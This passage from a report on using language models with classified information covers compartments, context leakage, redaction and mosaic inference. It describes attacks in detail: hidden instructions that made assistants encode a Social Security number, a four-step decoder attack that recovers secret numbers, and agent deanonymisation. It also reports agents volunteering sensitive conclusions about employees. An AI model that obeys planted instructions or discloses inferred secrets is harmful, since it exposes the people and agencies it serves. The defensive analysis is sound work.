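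Retrieval can fail in many ways, but most of these failures are easier to fix than a spill of classified data into a model's weights. Once someone corrects a label, the correction applies to the next search. The agency can also check each search against its access lists, but it can't trace an answer from the weights to its source document.

Without fine-tuning, a model lacks the familiarity with the agency's work that training provides, which is why Bhatt and colleagues prefer to use retrieval alongside fine-tuning. A reasonable compromise is to fine-tune on reports that all the model's users may read and keep compartmented documents in the retrieval system. The agency would still need to know exactly what it had used for training. Under Marine Corps guidance, as described in ExecutiveGov's *Marine Corps Issues Generative AI Guidance*, developers should have processes for documenting the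 source of training data before they build or fine-tune a model.

### When nobody can connect the compartments

Every design that respects compartments also prevents some useful discoveries. Suppose an informant in one compartment reports that a company is buying unusual pumps, and satellite images in another show new pipes at a remote site. Together they might reveal a weapons programme. If nobody belongs to both compartments, no user can load both modules or retrieve both reports, so the model cannot connect them.

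American agencies have suffered from such gaps before. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001, had a US visa. The FBI did not begin looking for him until August 2001. People and institutions caused that failure, but strictly separated models would reproduce the same divisions.

The FlexOlmo results give a small indication of what a model can gain from combining data. Across nine multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.7, and none of the seven models trained on a single specialised data set did better. The combined model scored 70.8. The tests covered general knowledge and reasoning, so they do not measure how often a model would connect two intelligence reports.

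An agency could let a model search all the compartments and tell two analysts only that they should talk. But even from that message, the analyst with the pump report would learn that another compartment has information on the same company or site. A safer option is to admit a few people to both compartments and give them a model that can use both. Ten compartments make 45 pairs, so officials would have to choose which pairs are worth the risk before they knew what the model might find.

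## Leakage from the text a model is working on

An agency that keeps every secret out of a model's weights may still have to include secrets in the model's input when a task requires them. The embassy's assistant, for example, drafted a press statement from a Secret negotiating brief.

Each token depends on the whole context, so the brief can affect every word of the statement, including words unrelated to the price. An instruction to keep the price secret adds more text to that context. This changes the token probabilities, but the output still depends on the brief.

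A secret in the text a model is working on may influence the model's wording without anyone intending it. A user may also ask for the secret and get it, or an outsider may hide instructions in a document that the model reads, and the model may follow them. Recent models are good at refusing direct requests but much worse at preventing the other two kinds of leak, so an agency that tests only whether its assistant refuses will overestimate how well it protects secrets.

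### A secret word in a story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A guesser, normally another copy of the same model, then read two stories written with different secret words and picked the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would score 50%. Each model faced about 400 of these choices, based on 15 words such as "violin", "patience" and "invoice".

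No story contained its secret word, but the guesser still did much better than chance for five of the seven models. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". In a harder test, the guesser had up to 20 attempts to name the exact word, with no candidates to choose from.

| Model | Right story picked, model told not to reveal the word (%) | Right story picked, model told to avoid all associations (%) | Exact word named, model told not to reveal it (out of 30) |
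|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 |

When the researchers told the models to avoid every theme, image and word associated with the secret, most scores fell far below 50%. The models avoided the secret so thoroughly that the other story looked like the better match. A guesser who knew this could always pick the story that looked like the worse match and would be right 91% of the time with GPT-5.4. The same strategy would be right only 58% of the time under the milder instruction.

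When told to hide the word "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a story about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also told to hide a secret word, set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the story whose secret word was "lighthouse".

With the stronger instruction, the guesser named the exact word for only 2 of 210 stories, compared with 45 before. The instruction would therefore protect an agency better against a reader with no idea what the secret is, but possibly worse against a foreign service that already has a shortlist.

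Leakage depended on how much freedom the model had. Short jokes leaked nothing, largely because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked clearly. Model size also mattered, since Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights leaked nothing detectable, while the guesser scored about 84% on one with 70 billion.

These percentages probably overstate the risk for an official document. A single word has more influence in a short prompt than in a real brief of many pages, and a press statement gives the model fewer choices than a story does. But the experiment shows that searching the output for the secret word is not enough to detect a leak.

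### A secret number in ordinary answers

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, recovered secret numbers from a model's answers to unrelated requests. They put a random number of one to eight digits in the instructions of eight commercial models, along with an order never to reveal it. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker buys access to the same commercial model and gives it instructions containing made-up secrets, so the attacker knows the right answer each time.
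2. The attacker makes harmless requests, such as asking for a list of random numbers, and collects the answers for many different secrets.
3. The attacker trains a small language model, the decoder, to predict the secret from the answers.
4. The attacker makes similar requests to the victim's assistant and runs the decoder on its answers.

The decoder recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, it recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% by chance. With eight digits, it got 41% of Gemini's individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance. It recovered nothing useful from Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano at four digits or more. These are best-case results because the researchers chose the request and decoder that worked best on each model.

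The likely cause is that a model avoids the number it is protecting even where the number would be harmless. Fairoze and colleagues measure this as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

where P(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers the model writes, and P(uniform) is how often it would appear by chance. A score of 1 means that it never appears.

Suppose an assistant protecting the number 47 writes 1,000 random two-digit numbers, from 00 to 99. Each should appear about ten times, and the chance that any other number is missing is less than 1%, so if 47 never appears, an attacker can infer that it is the protected number. Real models don't choose numbers evenly, so the attacker needs a decoder that has learned how the model usually chooses numbers. In the experiments, the decoder could not recover other numbers that were in the context but that the model had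 not been told to protect.

Similarly, an assistant that knows where a military exercise will take place might reveal the location by leaving it out whenever someone asks for a list of likely sites. Fairoze and colleagues did not test this, but they did test whether personal facts leak. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 some facts about a user, asked it to write routine messages, and trained a classifier to detect which facts had been in the context. The classifier detected 64% of the facts that were there and wrongly flagged about 32% of those that weren't. The signal is weak and comes from a single user's profile, but some of the facts the classifier detected did not appear in the message.

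Most of the leakage of longer numbers came from requests for random numbers. An agency could block those requests, but that would not stop all leakage. In a test with a one-digit secret, Opus also answered requests that real people had made to a chatbot. After every digit was removed from its answers, a decoder still identified the secret digit in 61% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

Training a model to follow instructions may make it leak more. The researchers tried to extract a two-digit secret from several versions of OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model, taken from different stages of its training. An attacker starts with log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, of uncertainty about such a secret. After the attack, 2.9 bits remained for the earliest version and 1.4 bits for the final one, equivalent to narrowing 100 candidates to about eight and about three, respectively.

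The four-digit attack on Opus cost about $5,000 in queries. The attacker pays this once and can then use the decoder against anyone on the same model. An agency can make the attack harder by fine-tuning a private version that outsiders can't query. But decoders trained on one model partly worked on others, so one trained on the commercial original might also work on the agency's version.

### Direct requests and secrecy instructions

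In the same experiments, all eight models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret number. This seems to be an improvement. In a 2024 test by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, which Holtzman and West cite, models revealed secrets 39–57% of the time despite privacy instructions. However, the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

An instruction to keep quiet is worth having, but a more forceful one can increase how much the model's wording leaks. Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder to recover a two-digit secret from a model's text. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a long, formal confidentiality policy, the decoder got 64% of the digits right. With a one-line instruction, it got 5%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about 70% with either instruction. The researchers had trained the decoder on a different instruction, so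 an attacker who retrained it might recover more under the short one.

Distraction can also reduce leakage. Holtzman and West told models to focus on a second, unrelated word as a decoy for the secret. For Llama 4, the guesser's score on the real secret fell to 51%, about chance, while the decoy leaked at 71%. The decoy did not help with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An agency should probably keep its secrecy instruction short and check that the model still refuses direct requests for the secret. No wording can guarantee that the secret won't leak, because the model processes the instruction and the secret together.

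### Hostile instructions in a document

A model receives its instructions and its documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers train it to give the agency's instructions priority, but no mechanism in the model enforces that priority. An outsider can therefore try to give the model instructions by putting them in an email, web page or report that enters its context, where a human reader may not notice them.

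Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to this because adversaries write much of what the agencies read. A foreign official who suspects that an agency intercepts their email could write a message intended for the agency's model.

Fairoze and colleagues tested hostile instructions on a realistic personal assistant. The assistant's context held up to 256,000 tokens of other material and a file with the user's nine-digit Social Security number. The researchers trained a separate model to write messages that made the assistant encode the digits in a harmless-looking feature of its replies. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model also received about 350 direct requests for the number, and neither disclosed any of it. The test does not measure how often the same hostile text would work inside a document, because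 the researchers sent it as messages to the assistant.

A filter that searched the replies for nine-digit numbers would have caught nearly all of Claude's 70 trials, because Claude wrote the number out in full in 69 of them. The same filter would have missed every successful attack on Gemini, which never wrote the number out in full. An attacker who knows about a filter can also optimize the hostile text to get past it.

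Hidden instructions can make a model disclose a secret only if the model has access to it and the attacker can see something the model produces. An agency can prevent the leak by removing either condition, even if it doesn't recognise the attack. For example, a session with no access to secret files could read an untrusted email and pass only a date from it to the session that has access.

### An agent's web searches

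An agent can disclose a secret before it writes an answer. Suppose an analyst asks it to compare a classified report on a foreign shipyard with public news. If the agent searches the web for the shipyard, a type of engine and a particular month, the search company can see what the analyst's agency is interested in and perhaps what it knows.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures this leakage with 1,001 research tasks, most of which combine invented company documents with public web pages. Each task is a chain of questions in which each answer is needed for the next question. In one example, an agent looks for the growth in a grocery chain's online traffic in 2020, which a private file gives as 15%. The next question contains that figure and requires a web search. The agent's early searches show what it was looking for and a later one includes "15%", so an observer who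 sees them all can work out the private fact.

The observer in the experiment was another model, which received only the web searches, in order. The researchers counted a leak if the observer recovered at least part of a private fact. Six open-weight models leaked in between 9.7% and 42.9% of tasks. In 2.3% to 14.6% of tasks, the observer recovered a private fact fully and correctly without a question to guide it.

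These rates are closer to a worst case than to normal use, because Gurung and colleagues chose questions that push agents to put private facts in their searches, and a real observer might see only some of the searches or find them mixed with other people's. But a better observer finds more, and the leak rate for one agent rose from 38% to 52% when they used Claude Opus 4.7 to analyse its searches.

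Warning the agents about leaks reduced the leak rate from 9.7% to 1.9% for Gemma 4 31B but made no difference to StepFun 3.5 Flash, which stayed at about 40%. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways. One rewarded it only for finding the right documents. The other also penalised searches that revealed a private fact, alone or combined with earlier searches. They also tried software that removes names and figures from searches before sending them.

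| Version of the agent | Tasks fully solved (%) | Tasks with a leak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7 | 34.0 |
| Original model, with names and figures from the private documents removed | 48.8 | 11.6 |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3 | 51.8 |
| Trained to solve tasks and avoid leaks | 58.1 | 6.5 |
| Trained for both, with names and figures from the private documents removed | 57.5 | 2.0 |
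| Trained for both, with all detected names and figures removed | 52.6 | 1.1 |

Training for results alone made the agent leak more, partly because it searched more. An agency that judges its agents only by how many tasks they complete could see the same effect. Training the agent not to leak worked well and barely reduced its performance, but some of the benefit might not carry over to an agency. The trained agent named the company in 17% of its searches, down from 43%, which would help an agency less if the search provider already knew who was asking from the account or network address.

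All these checks lower the leak rate, but not to zero. At 1.1%, an agency that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would leak something from about 11 of them.

### Files uploaded to a public chatbot

Staff can also put sensitive text into the context of a model that their agency does not control. In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala had done this while he was acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the US government's cyber defence. Senator Chuck Grassley's February letter to Gottumukkala quotes the report that he had uploaded "sensitive contracting documents" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer (Grassley, 2026).

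The documents that Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded to public ChatGPT while acting director of CISA were marked "for official use only", according to TRT World's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploads sensitive files to public ChatGPT* (2026), and the Department of Homeland Security assessed the damage. Public TV reported that none were classified, so this was not a spill in the strict sense. CISA blocks ChatGPT by default but had given him a temporary exception. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* quotes the agency as saying he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Public TV's report that monitoring systems detected the uploads in August. He has since moved to a post at the department's headquarters, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026).

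After an upload like this, the provider may hold several copies. OpenAI keeps a chat in the user's account until the user deletes it, then deletes it from its own systems within 30 days. A user who saved an uploaded file separately must also delete that copy, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. By default, OpenAI may also train its models on individual users' chats, and opting out covers only new conversations. OpenAI can keep even a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

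Legal obligations can override these deadlines. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other news organisations. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, but MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI would keep most of what it already held. OpenAI said in an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

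The CISA uploads fall within that period. If Gottumukkala used an ordinary account, deleting the chats might not have removed the files. Public reporting does not show whether OpenAI kept them. Grassley asked whether anyone had contacted the company to have them removed.

If the files had been classified, the court order could have kept the spilled data on a commercial system when security staff needed to delete it. The government could have asked the court for an exception, but it would have had to identify the chat, which would have drawn attention to it.

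Deleting everything after each session is still a useful safeguard. Later users can't retrieve a session once every copy is gone, but deletion can't undo what the model has already disclosed. It is safer for the provider never to store the text. OpenAI offers this arrangement, called zero data retention, to some business customers, and the court order did not affect them because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

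### Guarantees that do not depend on the model

To guarantee that an output reveals nothing about a secret, an agency needs the output to have the same probability whatever the secret is:

P(output | secret = a) = P(output | secret = b)

for every possible output and any two values a and b. Instructions, training and filters can bring a model closer to this, but nobody can show that they achieve it. Some measures outside the model can.

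The simplest defence is to remove the secret before the model reads the document. If software replaces the embassy's lowest price with a blank, the figure can't influence the model, however someone questions the model. An official with access can add the figure to an internal draft afterwards. This protects only what the software removes, so it fails if the price also appears in a footnote or if the model can work it out from the rest of the brief. Removing the secret also doesn't work when the task depends on it.

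An agent can avoid leaking a classified report through its web searches by finishing them all before it opens the report. The analyst's question must also contain no secrets, and the agent can't then search for more about what it finds in the report.

Information-flow labels are a more general solution. They apply the Bell–LaPadula rule against writing to a lower level to everything that leaves a session. The software gives each session a label, which starts at Unclassified. Whenever the model reads a document, the software raises the label to at least the document's level and adds its compartments. The software then allows an email, search or saved file to leave only if

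L(session) ≤ L(destination) and C(session) ⊆ C(destination)

where L is the level and C is the set of compartments. Once the embassy's assistant has read the Secret brief, the software blocks anything it writes from going to the public website. The software doesn't examine the words, so neither subtle wording nor a hidden instruction can get past it.

Blocking output based on document labels works only if the labels are correct and the software controls every output channel, including error messages. A block can also reveal that classified material exists, just as a count of hidden search results can. Before each session starts, the agency should therefore set the highest classification level the model may read, based on who will see the output.

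Labels also block the press statement that the embassy wanted, so someone must have the authority to release it. A reviewer would notice the lowest price in a draft but probably not a faint pattern in the choice of topics. What such a pattern reveals can be limited by restricting the assistant's choices. If the assistant may only pick one of 16 statements that officials wrote without using the brief, its choice can reveal at most log2(16), or 4, bits about the secret, even if a hostile instruction controls the choice. Sixteen such choices a day for a month could still reveal a lot.

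Searches from an isolated network can't reach an outside company, as long as nothing connects the network to the internet. Agents on it can search a stored copy of the web, which will be out of date. Imported documents can still contain hostile instructions. These can't make an agent send anything straight back to their author, but they could make it copy compartmented material into a file that unauthorized colleagues can open, so the agency also needs labels inside the network.

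## Reconstruction: inferring secrets from unclassified pieces

Labels can protect a secret only if someone has marked a document that contains it. If a model infers the secret from unclassified documents, its session stays at Unclassified and the software releases the answer.

Reconstruction, unlike extraction, does not need the secret text to have been in the training data. A model has reconstructed a secret if it could still give the answer after being retrained without any document that states the secret. Filtering and unlearning can't prevent reconstruction, because there is no secret text to remove.

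Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a model inferred a secret or learned it from leaked material. A commercial model that correctly gives the location of a covert base may have inferred it from planning notices, or its developer may have trained it on a leaked cable.

### Compilation and the mosaic theory

Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items only if the items together reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. Suppose a navy publishes a ship's fuel contract, a notice closing a harbour road and the date of a family day for the crew. If the three together reveal when the ship will sail, an official can classify the collection, but must be able to explain that it reveals the sailing date.

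If a blogger works out the sailing date from newspapers, the blog post does not become classified, because the government does not own or control it. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because the law treats it as secret no matter who produces it. The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

Intelligence officers use the term "mosaic" for inferring secrets from unclassified pieces. In February 2025 the New York Times reported that the CIA had sent the White House an unclassified email listing everyone it had hired in the previous two years, by first name and last initial. Officials hoped that omitting surnames would protect the new hires. Fredman (2025), in *The ‘Mosaic’ Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries*, argued that a foreign service could identify the officers by combining such a list with public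 data. Fredman, who spent 36 years at the CIA and the office that oversees US intelligence, writes that a service might, for example, correlate university enrolment, flight records and conference attendance lists to find people worth recruiting.

American courts have accepted the same reasoning under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, subject to exemptions. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the CIA to withhold the names of researchers in MKULTRA, a Cold War programme of experiments on controlling human behaviour. It also let the agency withhold the names of their institutions, because a knowledgeable observer could often use those to identify the researchers. In 2003 a federal appeals court let the Justice Department withhold the names of people detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government had argued that terrorists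 could use a full list to learn how the investigation was going. The court applied an exemption for law enforcement records, which extended the mosaic theory beyond intelligence sources.

David Pozen criticised this trend in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He accepted that the theory is basically sound, but argued that agencies were using it to make claims that nobody could disprove. An agency can say that almost any document might complete somebody's picture, and a judge who hasn't seen the other pieces has no basis for disagreeing. Pozen wanted courts to examine such claims more closely. Language models have made these claims more plausible since then, but they haven't made it easier for judges to check them.

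### How weak clues add up

A short calculation shows why the mosaic theory is basically sound, and also where it goes wrong. Suppose a government has built a secret facility at one of 1,000 possible sites. Without further information, each site has a probability of 0.1%. An analyst then finds three clues: a tender for heavy electrical cable, a job advertisement for guards and a notice about widening a road. Each clue is ten times as likely to appear at the true site as at any particular wrong one. If the clues are independent, the analyst can multiply the odds:

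odds after = odds before × 10 × 10 × 10

The odds start at 1 to 999 and end at 1,000 to 999, which is a probability of about 50%.

Counting sites gives the same answer. Suppose each clue fits the true site and a tenth of the wrong ones. The cable tender leaves about 100 wrong sites, the job advertisement leaves about ten of those, and the road notice leaves about one. The analyst then has to choose between that site and the true one.

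| Independent clues | Probability of the true site |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 5 | 99% |

All five clues are equally informative, but an official who reviews only the first will see the probability rise to 1% and reasonably consider it harmless. The official who reviews the third has a much harder decision to make, even though the document may look just as dull.

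Real clues are rarely independent. An ordinary data centre also needs heavy cable, guards and a wider road. If every wrong site that fits the tender also fits the other two clues, about 100 wrong sites fit all three, and the true probability is still only 1%. An analyst who multiplies the clues as if they were independent will report 50%. A language model can make the same mistake if it treats twenty news articles as twenty clues when all of them rest on one planning notice.

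False clues also reduce the probability. Suppose each clue has a one in five chance of having nothing to do with the facility, so that it fits the true site no more often than any other. The factor for each clue then falls from 10 to 8.2, and the final probability falls from 50% to about 36%. A clue the government has planted does more damage. If the analyst trusts it and crosses off every site that doesn't fit, they eliminate the true site and are left with about one wrong site.

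### Facts that no training document states

The best-known experiment on this kind of inference is now mainly of historical interest because it used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether removing every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data would keep a model from learning it. Treutlein and colleagues gave five cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each city. Each statement gave the city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, with small errors added to the distances. No single statement revealed which city it was.

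When the researchers then asked what the code name stood for, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to choose a typical food of the city, giving the correct answer a probability of 57% on a list that included foods from neighbouring countries.

The model did this without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in its context, it essentially failed. But they did not let the model reason step by step, as current models routinely do, so the result doesn't show that an agency today is safer if it supplies documents as context. A current model could also write a short program to find the point that best fits the distances.

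GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, but the researchers still called the ability unreliable and doubted that models of the time would show it in dangerous settings. Follow-up work has found similar effects. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites research in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned from examples, even though the training data never described it.

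If an agency fine-tuned a model on routine reports, deleting every sentence that names a submarine's home port would not remove that information from the training data if thousands of supply records still implied it.

### From online posts to real names

Models can also infer personal facts from people's writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models comments from real Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test covered 520 profiles and eight traits, and GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. With three guesses, accuracy reached 95%. The average covers both easy and hard traits. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as people and worked 240 times as fast. Using software to remove identifying details from the comments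 first did not prevent the inferences.

By 2026, researchers were testing agents that could search for the missing pieces themselves. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes someone who posts a conference's acceptance email with their name masked and calls it their "first paper". In another post they mention good food near campus, and the platform shows which city they are in. An agent can compare these details with the conference's public list of papers, authors and universities. Neither post contains the person's name, and the public list does not connect anyone with the account.

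Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an LLM agent with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The users had all linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed these links and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and declined to answer in most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

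In another experiment, the researchers matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles with a fixed procedure instead of an agent. They set its confidence threshold so that 99% of the matches it returned would be right. The procedure found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an older technique that used no language model. Without its final step, in which a model reasons about the best candidates, it found only 4.4%.

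A foreign service might try the same approach on suspected intelligence officers, but it would probably succeed less often. People who link to their own LinkedIn page are not hiding, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are easier to identify than most. A covert officer writes less online and may have a false history. But the researchers expect the rate of wrong answers to stay about the same, because a well-calibrated system should decline to answer when the evidence is weak.

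### Agents that volunteer the conclusion

All these experiments asked the model for the hidden fact, but an agent can also combine pieces and report the result without being asked. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an employee's weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant bill, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete clauses. It concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report to the employee's manager.

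The researchers built 1,000 invented tasks of this kind. Each task needed information from two to five sources, which supported a sensitive conclusion only when combined. The task did not require that conclusion. On average, six models, including GPT-5.4, completed 98% of the tasks and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% with two sources to 93.4% with five. It was still 82.3% in the one-third of tasks whose wording gave the fewest hints.

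The researchers designed every task so that the inference was possible and the necessary pieces were easy to find, so these figures do not estimate how often ordinary office work leaks secrets. In a real intelligence problem, there may be only five relevant documents among millions. But the experiment does show that models tend to volunteer such conclusions. For example, an agent preparing an unclassified logistics summary might add, unprompted, that the deliveries suggest a deployment in March.

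Privacy instructions helped only a little. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, four of the models leaked in 81.4% of tasks, and the most effective of three instructions lowered this to 69.8%. Fine-tuning one model to leave out such conclusions reduced its leak rate on a separate set of tasks from 78.4% to 64.8%. In 11% of the cases with reasoning switched on, the conclusion appeared in the model's written reasoning but not in its answer. An agency that stores that reasoning in an unclassified log could therefore create a classified record without anyone seeing it.

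*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, found that leaks through combination were among the least studied risks. It recommends information-flow control as the most useful single defence. To prevent these leaks, the agency would need rules for combinations as well as labels on individual files. One such rule might raise the session to Secret once the agent has read both the fuel contract and the crew's calendar. Like the compilation rule, these rules would cover only combinations that officials had already noticed. The list of rules would also need strong protection, since it would show a reader exactly which documents to combine.

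### Guessing redacted text

A redacted document shows the text around a secret and often the secret's length. In 2004 the cryptographers David Naccache and Claire Whelan used these clues to infer a blacked-out word in a declassified intelligence briefing for President George W. Bush. They identified the font, measured the gap and searched a dictionary for words of the right width, which left about 1,500. The word before the gap was "an", which reduced the list to about 350. They then judged which candidates made sense and settled on "Egyptian".

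Language models could do the last step much better than a dictionary, since developers train them to do something close to predicting a missing word from its surroundings. Klein (2024) argues in *AI and Declassification* that a foreign service could go further by fine-tuning a model on stolen and declassified American documents. The model might then pick up habits that officials don't know they have, such as the adjectives they use about one kind of technology. A service with both the redacted and full versions of some documents could also train the model on the differences.

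Klein warns of this but does not report a test. The closest measured evidence comes from Lermen and colleagues, who ran their agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. The agent identified nine people from 33 transcripts, as far as the researchers could judge by hand. It was probably wrong about two more and gave no name for the other 22. The clue was usually the scientist's description of their research, which is hard to redact without making the interview pointless.

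If the full document is kept out of the training data, a model can't fill the gaps from memory, but it can still guess them from context. The agency can reveal less of that context. Klein describes a Canadian practice that replaces the secret words with a general phrase in square brackets, such as "specific activity". This hides the length of the original, but readers can no longer see what the page looked like and have to trust whoever wrote the phrase. Klein therefore wants the court or committee that wrote the document to draft the phrase, and the intelligence agency only to check that it is unclassified.

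### The withdrawn weapons-testing reports

In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon restricted documents that had been public for up to 25 years because it feared AI could combine unclassified details to infer secrets. The documents were the annual reports of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions before the armed forces buy them in bulk. Congress created the office in 1983, partly because soldiers in Vietnam had died with jammed M16 rifles that nobody had tested properly.

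On 30 July the office removed the links to its annual reports from its website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to staff and some contractors after an FBI background check.

The Pentagon's explanation was a mosaic argument. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the department as warning that adversaries could use AI and other tools to turn scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". This is plausible. For example, a report might mention that a helicopter's gearbox overheats, a budget document might show that the replacement part is two years late, and a maintenance contract might reveal which squadrons still fly with the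 old part.

But the department did not say that the reports were classified, individually or as a compilation, and it published no test showing what a model could infer from them. In a letter of 12 August published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked what analysis had led to the decision and requested an answer by 26 August. At the end of the month, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) described the request without mentioning a reply.

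The legal objection is strong because federal law requires the testing office to give Congress a version of its report that is unclassified and needs no restrictions on distribution. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, points to another statute that requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website. POGO sees no obvious way for operational security concerns to override either law. The law already lets the Pentagon protect a sensitive weakness by describing it only in a classified version.

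Critics also doubt the motive. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered deep cuts to the same office, and its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults as a result. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon blocked the GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter as controlled unclassified information. The GAO said this had not happened to any of its yearly F-35 reports in two decades.

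The Pentagon had also taken the reports off its website before, after the attacks of September 2001, when AI was not the reason. Tom Christie, who ran the office at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Years later, the public edition omitted information on 22 programmes. Breaking Defense (2022) noted that the public edition no longer assessed the CH-53K, a Marine Corps helicopter with more than 100 known technical flaws. The Pentagon has wanted to limit these reports since before language models existed, though this does not show that the concern about AI is insincere.

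The removal came too late to protect the old reports. The office had deleted the links but not the files, and on 17 August POGO found that anyone with the address or a search engine could still reach the reports on the Pentagon's website. POGO then published its own collection. Any foreign intelligence service interested in American weapons had 25 years to download the reports, and models trained on the public web may have learned parts of them. The people most likely to lose access are those who never saved a copy, such as local journalists and new congressional staff.

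Withholding future reports could work better, because nobody has copies yet. It would also protect more valuable information, since a weakness found this year is more likely to be unrepaired than one from 2003. But it would harm oversight more for the same reason. Congress uses the reports when it decides which weapons to fund, and an undisclosed fault can kill the weapon's own users even if no enemy exploits it.

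### The ACME pilot

Two months after restricting the testing reports, the Pentagon began a project that could lead it to release more documents. On 5 October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. His memo gives the department six months to begin a small deployment. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative record of all the department's original classification decisions, which designated officials have always made themselves. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) covered the system in late November.

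The present system needs help. DefenseScoop reports that hundreds of officials make original classification decisions with outdated software, and that they make many errors and frequently over-classify. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If software reviewed them all and wrongly released one page in 1,000, it would release 140,000 pages that should have stayed secret.

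Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could correct many wrong markings and help information reach allies who need it. He thought most information was not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that AI could also misclassify documents faster than people do, and he raised the problem of aggregation. If AI speeds up declassification, an adversary will have more declassified pieces from which to infer what is still secret.

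The site calculation shows why reviewing each document carefully does not prevent reconstruction. A reviewer, human or machine, could correctly judge that each of three documents reveals almost nothing by itself, and release all three. ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot* reports that an earlier system, which learned from reviewers' past decisions, was 97% accurate. That figure measures decisions about single records, so a system could score 100% and still release records that together reveal a secret.

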